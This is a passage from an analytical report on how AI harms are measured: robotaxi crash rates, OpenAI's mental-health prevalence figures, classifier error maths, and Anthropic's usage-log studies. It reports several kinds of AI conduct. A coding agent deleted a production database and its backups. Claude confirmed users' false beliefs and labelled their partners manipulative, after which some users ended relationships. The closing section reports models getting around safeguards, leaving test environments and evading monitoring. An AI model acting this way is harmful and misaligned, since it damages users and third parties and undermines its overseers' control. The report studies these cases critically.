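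Over those months the raw count was flat, changing by −0.007 incidents a month. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would add up to about 1.1 over four years, a large fall for a rate that averages 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant. The slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.065 to +0.019 a month, so the data are compatible with a steep fall, no change or a moderate rise.

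Abraham and colleagues accept that the trend isn't statistically significant, yet they conclude that more driving, rather than more risk per mile, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but their data can't establish it. Whether the raw count shows a significant trend also depends on the method. Over the full 128 months, a straight line fitted to the counts shows no significant change (p = 0.775), while a model designed for counts shows a 44% increase every 37 months (p = 0.007).

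Even a significant fall in this reporting rate could be because the cars became safer or because journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi crashes. If the mileage omits commercial trips, the denominator is also too small, and the shortfall grows as companies move from testing to paid service.

The study compares its rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It calls the two comparable but urges caution. The rates are similar in size but count different kinds of events. If AIID holds about 8% as many events as the state's file, a rate based on the state's collisions would be around 20 per million miles. That would not be a fair comparison with human drivers either, because companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers seldom report to the police.

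### Can experts read the incident record correctly?

Abraham and colleagues show that their statistical methods fail on AIID data alone, but argue that people can do better. They write in the abstract that the case study shows an informed panel of experts can combine its knowledge with incident data to judge the state of a risk. But they describe no panel in the study. They read the incidents themselves and refer to what they would expect a panel to do.

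They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, because doing so would cost them money. If safety rarely gets worse, changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in the number of miles driven. They then looked for incidents that marked a change in how many cars were on the road, and chose Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that signalled the company's expansion, and the Cruise crash in October 2023 that ended it.

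Abraham and colleagues say the human reading identified two of the most important shifts in the state's record. The nearest shifts, in December 2021 and August 2023, are six months and two months from the dates they chose. The February 2016 incident came before the collision data began. So the human reading found the approximate dates of two of the five shifts, the same number as the algorithm. It may still be more useful, because it let the authors explain why the shifts happened and the algorithm did not.

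The exercise was also not blind. Abraham and colleagues set the mandatory data aside for this part, but they had analysed them elsewhere in the same study. Their assumption about safety also presupposes an answer to the question a harm rate is meant to address. If r cannot rise, every increase in incidents must come from E or p, so an increase caused by a faulty software update would look like the result of putting more cars on the road. Abraham and colleagues concede that their method identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

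To test this claim, several experts who had not seen the state's data could each date the shifts using AIID alone, and someone else could score their answers. Until somebody does this, the study supports only the narrower conclusion that people who know an industry can use incident reports to notice when companies enter or leave it.

### Waymo's crashes per million miles

A usable rate needs crashes and miles from the same cars, and a baseline from human drivers on similar roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) combines these for Waymo, which runs robotaxis without anyone behind the wheel. The study took crashes from the reports Waymo files under NHTSA's order and mileage from the company's published figures, up to the end of January 2025. The baseline was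 human drivers' crashes in similar vehicles, on similar roads and in the same areas.

Compared with the human baseline, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes in which someone reported an injury, an air bag deployed, or police suspected a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent.

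The human figures need a correction because drivers do not report every crash. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 32% of crashes with injuries and 60% of those with only property damage. For crashes with any reported injury, the baseline is adjusted upwards:

corrected human rate = police-recorded rate / (1 − 0.32)

Suppose, using invented figures, that police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a robotaxi company reports 1. The robotaxis then have 50% fewer injury crashes. Correcting for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police raises the human rate to 2.94, which means the robotaxis have 66% fewer. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the 32%, which critics can dispute because it is a national estimate applied to particular cities. Crashes with air bag deployments or serious injuries are less likely to go unreported,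 and the study found that robotaxis had fewer of these even without the correction.

Waymo's own employees wrote the comparison. Outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, but they had to take the mileage from the company. California's new quarterly reports should let them check some of that mileage. The human baseline also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi could be safer than that baseline and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Whether that matters depends on who would otherwise be driving.

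The comparison covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the true rate were that high, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−0.0000000109 × n), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were about a fifth of that, and any death would raise the requirement.

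These are serious disputes about figures that someone has estimated, such as the 32% correction, or counted, such as the mileage. An equivalent dispute about the 35 ChatGPT incidents in AIID isn't possible, because the probability that an incident is recorded is unknown.

### The conditions for a measurable rate

The first condition is a legal duty to report, backed by penalties. This keeps the probability that an incident is recorded high and fairly stable, even when public attention moves elsewhere. Employers have no comparable duty in hiring. Santoro points out that they don't have to disclose when they use AI to help screen an applicant, and that the companies selling the software don't report how many applicants it handles.

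Someone must also be able to identify the operators. California issues permits to named companies, can require them to explain an incident, and can restrict or suspend their fleets if they give misleading information. When Cruise stopped its cars, the effect appeared in the collision record within months. No company controls deepfake software once thousands of people have copied it, so Abraham and colleagues had to use the popularity of software projects as a proxy for exposure to deepfakes.

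Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile. A mile on a motorway is less risky than a mile in central San Francisco, but analysts can adjust for the type of road. Incidents involving human drivers can also be counted per mile, which gives a baseline. Deepfakes have no such unit. Santoro suggests counting the files, the people who see them or the situations where they could do damage, and each would give a different rate.

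The last condition is a visible outcome. A collision has a time and a place and usually leaves damage that other people can see, whereas a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. California requires each test car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep that data for three years. Investigators can use it to establish what the car did, although a crash report alone does not show who was at fault.

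## How AI companies measure risky conversations in their own logs

Usually only the user and the company have a record of a chatbot conversation, so the public depends largely on companies to say how common risky conversations are. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent in an October 2025 post.

### From a written definition to a published share

A company first defines which conversations count as risky. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's "taxonomies", detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. A looser definition would raise the count even if users' behavior stayed the same.

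An automated classifier then applies the definition to real conversations. OpenAI's post doesn't describe its classifier in detail, but *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes one used on conversations with a mental health chatbot, whose users had agreed to share their data. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For the main accuracy check, the researchers counted a conversation as risky if the model flagged it at least three times.

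Next, people check a sample of the classifier's decisions. If risky cases are rare, a random sample will contain hardly any, so researchers often pick a sample that over-represents them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which covers signs of psychological risk in chatbot responses, used such a sample of 644 responses, labeled by a single human annotator. The automated labels matched the annotator's 92.4% of the time overall, and between 83.1% and 98.9% of the time for individual risk factors. According to the paper, these figures describe the chosen sample and don't give the accuracy across all traffic.

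*Beyond Simulations* did use a random sample, of 600 conversations, which clinicians reviewed without seeing the automated labels. If reviewers find no missed cases among n randomly sampled conversations, the true share of missed cases is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. On ChatGPT, that limit would be more than three times the 0.15% of users OpenAI is trying to measure, and a random sample of 600 users would include, on average, fewer than one of them.

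The last step is to divide the number of cases by the total number of users or messages and publish the share.

### Clio: summaries instead of transcripts

A fixed taxonomy covers only the problems its designers thought of, and human review requires someone to read private conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to avoid both problems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model first extracts attributes such as topic and language from each conversation. Software then converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, giving similar descriptions similar numbers, and uses those numbers to group the conversations into clusters. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse without opening a conversation.

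Clio protects privacy in four ways. It instructs the model to omit private information when summarising a conversation, and again when summarising a cluster. It discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes any summary that still contains private details. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private data in the resulting clusters.

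To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

This accuracy is enough to establish that web and mobile app development makes up over 10% of conversations on Claude's consumer service. It's less reassuring for a harm found in 0.15% of conversations, because the 6% error rate is 40 times that share. The privacy rules also hide rare events, since Clio deletes any pattern confined to a handful of accounts. The published results exclude business customers.

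Clio is therefore better at discovering unexpected kinds of use than at measuring rare ones. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. It also used Clio to find conversations that its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged or missed.

### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI published the shares in the table below on 27 October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into numbers of people.

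| Sign | Share of users active in a week | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs and appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million people, if the rows overlap completely, and 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

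The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The user figure would presumably be higher under the broader definition.

A weekly share doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.2 million people had these conversations every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The actual total must be between these figures, but OpenAI didn't report how many users reappear from week to week.

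The figures also count only what people tell ChatGPT. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That yearly figure for one age group in one country isn't directly comparable with 0.15% of users worldwide in a week, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users at risk say nothing explicit to the chatbot in a given week.

### Prevalence, improvement and test scores

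The same post also gives two other kinds of figures, which describe ChatGPT's responses rather than its users. For the first, OpenAI estimates how much the rate of responses that didn't fully meet its standards fell in real traffic. The second is performance on deliberately difficult tests, which OpenAI scored automatically. Clinicians separately compared the new model's responses with those of an older model, GPT-4o.

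| Area | Fall in undesired responses in real traffic | Automated test score, before and after the update | Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's headline claim of 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses comes from the real-traffic column. It compares an October 2025 update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, but OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the remaining rate can't be calculated from the claim. A 65% fall would leave 3.5% of responses in risky conversations undesired if the starting rate had been 10%, but 0.35% if it had been 1%.

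The test scores do have a baseline, but they overstate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases where existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and that error rates don't represent average traffic. This also makes the improvement hard to interpret. If the cases came from the August model's own failures, a new model that was equally good overall but failed on different cases would still score higher.

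The name of these tests, "Production Benchmarks", can be confusing because "production" normally means real use. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what they test. The distinction between test results and real use also matters for Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of unsuitable responses, because it relies on OpenAI's test results.

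### Why rare cases produce so many false flags

A classifier can miss real cases and flag harmless ones. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it depends on the prevalence π as well:

precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

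Suppose 0.15% of a million weekly users, or 1,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. Its specificity determines how many of the other 998,500 people it would wrongly flag.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Share of all users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% | 0.23% |
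| 99% | 1,350 | About 10,000 | 12% | 1.13% |

At this prevalence, a drop of less than one percentage point in specificity can turn a classifier whose flags are mostly right into one whose flags are wrong about seven times out of eight. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* reports 92.4% agreement, but a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 92.4% would be right in fewer than 2% of its flags.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 99% sensitivity and specificity, for example, about 99% of the people flagged would be healthy.

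The best balance between missed cases and false flags depends on what a flag is for. A false flag does little damage if it only makes ChatGPT suggest a helpline, but other flags have more serious consequences. OpenAI has described a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. At the time of that description, the company didn't refer self-harm cases to the police. Counting the flags from a classifier designed to catch as many people in danger as possible will overstate prevalence.

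An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them:

real share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. OpenAI calls 0.15% an estimate but doesn't say whether it corrected it for classifier errors. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the real share is about 0.056%, or roughly 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. With a specificity of 99.85%, the classifier would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them had mentioned suicide. The real share could also be higher than 0.15%. If the classifier raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the real share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people.

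False flags can also add up across messages. If a classifier checks every message and wrongly flags one in 10,000, about 0.5% of people who send 50 harmless messages in a week will have at least one flagged. That is over three times OpenAI's published share for suicidal planning or intent.

Human reviewers can measure false flags fairly easily. If they found none in a random sample of 3,000 harmless cases, they could be 95% confident that specificity was above about 99.9%. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, the 150 missed people are among nearly a million unflagged users, so reviewers would have to examine about 6,650 users to find one.

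The reviewers may also disagree. In OpenAI's study, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which includes agreement by chance. If half the responses were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the clinicians' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. The clinicians disagreed about ChatGPT's responses, so their disagreement casts more direct doubt on the 65% to 80% improvement than on the 0.15% figure.

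Judging whether a user is in danger could be just as difficult in borderline conversations. But clinicians could easily tell that most conversations, such as requests for recipes, contain no suicide plan, so 99.9% specificity across all traffic is plausible. Because clear cases of danger are so rare, however, even a small number of borderline conversations could change the published share substantially.

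### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, to see whether changes to the model had made the problems less common. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests based on simulated long conversations and reported more than 900 million weekly users, but gave no new prevalence figures.

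By contrast, OpenAI made mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard pre-release tests, starting with GPT-5.1. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that newer models had followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* presented a public test developed with more than 80 mental health experts. The test contains 1,215 artificial conversations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, and 28.3% of them depict emergencies. That percentage doesn't measure how often emergencies occur on ChatGPT, and the test's developers caution that its mix of topics doesn't reflect real traffic.

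OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, gave figures from real use. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. These figures measure exposure but don't show how many teenagers discussed suicide or self-harm.

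Journalists still use the old share because there is no newer one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, multiplied the 0.15% by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. With the one billion users that OpenAI claimed in September, the result would be 1.5 million. The estimate has risen from 1.2 million only because the number of users has grown. OpenAI has since replaced the model and gained perhaps 200 million users, so the actual share could have risen or fallen.

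### Can outsiders trust the count?

OpenAI chose the categories, the classifier, the week and the date of publication. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company hadn't explained why it measured these problems but not others, such as substance abuse, and hadn't committed to regular updates. It called for independent audits and for measures to show the public whether harms were falling over time.

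In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu recounts a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. She points out that the October post announced the 65% to 80% improvement in its subtitle. A company that published prevalence figures only when it had an improvement to announce would mislead the public, even if every figure were correct.

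But selective publication doesn't always make a company look good. OpenAI could have avoided headlines about more than a million suicidal users a week by publishing only the improvement. Tamkin and colleagues also mention a commercial reason not to publish, which is that usage data can reveal a company's customer base to competitors. If such pressures discourage companies from publishing, a company that does publish may look worse than one that never measured the problem.

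Outsiders can test a company's detection systems by creating accounts and typing in cases they have written. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested a feature that alerts parents in this way. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered one. OpenAI replied that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that runs the institute, said some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to The Straits Times.

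If the institute is right, the alert system has poor sensitivity for new accounts. This doesn't show that OpenAI undercounted suicidal conversations in 2025, because the company may measure prevalence with a different classifier or different thresholds. Planted cases also can't show how many real users are in danger. To estimate that number, an independent researcher would need a random sample of real conversations and the classifier's decisions on them.

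Even so, OpenAI's figures are the best available evidence of how many people have these conversations with ChatGPT. The 35 ChatGPT incidents from 2025 in the AI Incident Database are there only because someone reported them, while the logs include conversations that nobody else knew about. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother told NPR that Rottenberg had hidden the extent of her distress from her family and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Rottenberg had confided in ChatGPT, in an exchange of nearly 1,800 pages.

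The estimates are useful even if they are imprecise. If the 0.15% were wrong by a factor of three, the number of people would have been 400,000 or 3.6 million a week, and either figure would justify testing how ChatGPT responds to these people.

OpenAI could make the figures more useful by running the 2025 classifier, with the same definitions, on a sample of current traffic. Even if the classifier made many mistakes, the comparison would be informative as long as its error rates stayed the same. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, if real cases doubled from 0.15% to 0.3% of users, the flagged share would rise by about 57%, which would understate the increase but show the right direction.

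## Why usage logs rarely show what happened afterwards

Usage logs usually don't show what a user did after a conversation or how it turned out, so even a classifier that never made a mistake would only count conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, looked for what evidence there was of what happened afterwards. They analysed 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample of consumer use of Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

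### The potential for distortion, and signs of it

The study is about disempowerment. By its definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values.

A transcript rarely settles any of this. If a user asks Claude to write a break-up message and then sends it, only the user can know whether it expressed what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. A doctor could override a patient's wishes, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest.

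The team therefore measured the potential for distortion separately from what it calls actualized distortion. A conversation has the potential for distortion if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, rules on who is right in a quarrel, or scripts one personal decision after another. Actualized distortion requires evidence in the text that the distortion occurred, such as a user writing that they quit their job because of a false belief Claude had supported, or that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

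Even actualized distortion isn't always harm in the ordinary sense, because a user who says Claude has convinced them of something false counts as a case whether or not they act on the belief.

### How the team rated the conversations

The study used Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing conversations without staff reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical requests. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the three kinds of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs about reality, letting a mistaken statistic pass is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. Opus also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, including the user's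 vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude. If a conversation reached moderate or severe potential, Opus checked it for signs of actualized distortion.

To test the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test because each scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The test also counts a mix-up between moderate and severe as agreement, although the published share of severe cases depends on telling the two apart.

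In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

The check for actualized distortion was tested much less because cases are so rare. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with their judgment on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many during their search for those examples. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give an error rate, and the confidence intervals below account only for sampling error.

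### Why 0.048% divided by 0.076% is not a conversion rate

| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actualized distortion | 95% confidence interval for those signs | Approximate number with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% | 720 |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected | Not given | 0 |
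| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% | 270 |

Opus looked for signs of actualized distortion in moderate conversations as well as severe ones, so many of the 720 conversations where it found them may not have been severe. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 therefore doesn't show that severe conversations distort the user's beliefs 63% of the time.

A better denominator combines the moderate and severe conversations. The grouping by theme included 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. If these were all the cases in the December sample, about 10% showed signs that the distortion occurred. On the same assumption, the figure for actions is 270 out of 13,172, or 2%.

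The 10% includes only cases in which the user said they had come away with a false belief, so it isn't the chance of coming away with one either. Leaving classifier errors aside, the log would look the same whether half the affected users said so or only one in ten did. The true share would be 20% in the first case and 100% of the 7,200 users in the second.

The definition explains much of the zero for value judgments. A belief counts if the user expresses firm conviction about something false, but a value judgment counts only if the user adopts a moral position from Claude and later disowns it, in the same conversation, because of Claude's influence. Someone who stays content with the position is never counted. Sharma and colleagues had no positive example to test this part of the classifier on, and they warn that the zero doesn't prove there were no cases. Their separate sample of conversations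 with user ratings apparently did contain some, since they report how users rated them.

The 720 and 270 still show that some users report consequences. In one group of about 50 conversations, users described ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or losing money after Claude endorsed conspiracy theories and other false beliefs. Most still held the belief. In another group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. These are users' own accounts, summarised by a model, and nobody contacted the people involved.

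### How the outcome gets lost

Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound, mainly because many users never come back to report what happened. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to reopen the conversation and say so, and someone who never realises the advice was bad has no reason to.

The classifier's rules widen this gap. They exclude plans, so a user who writes "I'm going to" and then leaves isn't counted, even if they carry out the plan an hour later. When the evidence is ambiguous, the classifier defaults to "unknown". These rules prevent false alarms but also miss real cases.

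Users who do come back often start a new conversation. The team analysed each conversation in isolation for privacy reasons, so it couldn't connect advice with regret the user expressed in a later conversation. The later conversation might not count as a case of harm either. Opus only looked for actualized distortion where it had found moderate or severe potential for distortion, and a user who complains about earlier advice may get a sensible reply that shows no such potential. Anthropic also keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, which rules out tracing harms that take years to appear.

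Sometimes the person harmed is not the user. In the study, distorted beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude called users' partners manipulative or narcissistic on the user's word alone, and some users ended relationships as a result. The log contains only the user's account, which the partner can't correct. The study also leaves out most deliberate harm to others. Its first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, and using Claude to deceive somebody else doesn't count as distortion because the user knows the truth. These exclusions suit a study of what happens to users, but its figures therefore provide almost no information about victims of fraud or harassment.

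Another company's product can also stand between the provider and the people affected. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran on an Anthropic model inside a tool called Cursor. The agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for managing rentals, and the resulting 30-hour outage disrupted the platform's customers. Anthropic's records would not normally show that these customers existed, because they dealt with PocketOS, which used the model through Cursor.

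All these routes make the count too low, but other errors can make it too high. A belief must be false to count as reality distortion, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check whether a user's neighbour really is spying on them, so some apparent delusions may be true. The missed cases probably outnumber these, so it is fair to call the count a "likely" lower bound, but a strict minimum would require a measured rate of false alarms.

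Usage logs also miss good outcomes in the same ways. In its post about the study, Anthropic describes AI's influence on users in this area as helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may well be right, but a log can't confirm that a relationship improved or ended.

Outcomes are probably missing from usage logs most often where the risk is highest. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Programmers often paste the resulting error message back into the chat, but people who ask about a relationship don't need to report how their partner reacted.

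### Why user ratings do not fill the gap

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If people gave a thumbs down to conversations that later harmed them, these ratings could serve as an easily collected proxy for outcomes.

Sharma and colleagues tested this idea on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were below average when users showed signs that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, which the definition usually ties to regret. Users therefore gave low ratings mainly when they already knew something had gone wrong.

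The comparison is limited because the people who rate conversations are a self-selected minority, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But a company that measured safety by user approval would have counted as successes many of the conversations in which Claude confirmed a false belief.

The study's only trend over time also comes from the ratings sample, because Anthropic keeps that data for longer. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A change in topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. New Claude models released at about that time may have contributed. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, which would raise the measured share even if their lives were no worse.

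### How many deaths to expect if the chatbot has no effect

Even if a provider learned what happened to every user, it would still need a baseline for how many of those outcomes would have occurred anyway. For the most serious outcome, that baseline is very large.

The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Applied to a fixed group of 800 million people, the number of weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025, it gives:

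800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

That is nearly 1,400 deaths a week among people who use ChatGPT, assuming ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it in the days before they died, simply because they used it every week. Some would have written about their distress. A journalist or lawyer looking for such cases could therefore find a great many, even if the chatbot had caused none of the deaths.

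The estimate of 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users is rough, since they differ from the world's population in age, country and much else. If the right suicide rate for them were 8 per 100,000, the expected number would be 64,000, and at 10 it would be 80,000. This uncertainty is much larger than many effects that would matter. If ChatGPT raised the number of suicides among its users by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but a comparison with the general rate could not detect that increase or a decrease of the same size.

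Looking only at users who mention suicide makes the baseline smaller but harder to estimate. OpenAI's 0.15% corresponds to 1.2 million people in one week. At the general rate, about 108 of them would die by suicide over the following year. But people who describe a suicide plan are at much higher risk. If their risk were ten times as high (an invented multiple), the expected number would be 1,080, again with no effect from ChatGPT. An analyst who compared those 1,080 deaths with the 108 expected at the general rate would wrongly attribute the other 972 to the chatbot.

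A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves is evidence about that person's death, and the baseline does not excuse what the chatbot said. The baseline does limit what anyone can infer from the total. To estimate an effect, researchers have to compare similar people who had different exposure, as trials and some studies of health records do.

### Agents record actions, but not always consequences

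AI agents act through software by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to run a program, edit a file or send an email, and the provider can log each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 of these calls, sampled from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products.

Claude classified the calls and labelled 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some human appeared to be involved in 73%, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so these two shares are probably too high. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

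Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is harmful. An email to a customer can't be unsent, but most do no damage. Deleting a database can be reversed while a backup survives, but it can still do harm, and a single tool call may not show whether there is a backup.

The percentage also depends on the unit. At 0.8%, the sample contained about 8,000 irreversible calls, or one in 125. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to finish a task, and irreversible calls fall at random. The chance that the task includes at least one is:

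1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

In practice such calls will cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of tasks could be far lower. Anthropic can't calculate that share from this data because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long programming jobs with hundreds of small edits, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls.

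Some logged actions may not have happened. One group of calls appeared to place cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic cannot tell whether real money moved. It believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests. A harm rate based on this log would therefore include simulated actions in its denominator and possibly simulated harms in its numerator.

Anthropic can see more in Claude Code, its programming agent, because it can follow a session from start to finish. New users let the agent work without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

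An interruption may mean that the user caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so interruptions could provide data on near misses. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The log also ends before anyone uses the finished software, so it won't include a fault that appears a month later.

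A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. It estimates that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months, based on what freelancers charge for similar work. This is also a proxy, because it values the task the user requested and doesn't show whether the result was worth that much.

### Tens of thousands of episodes under review

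In *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around safeguards, leaving restricted test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said that most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

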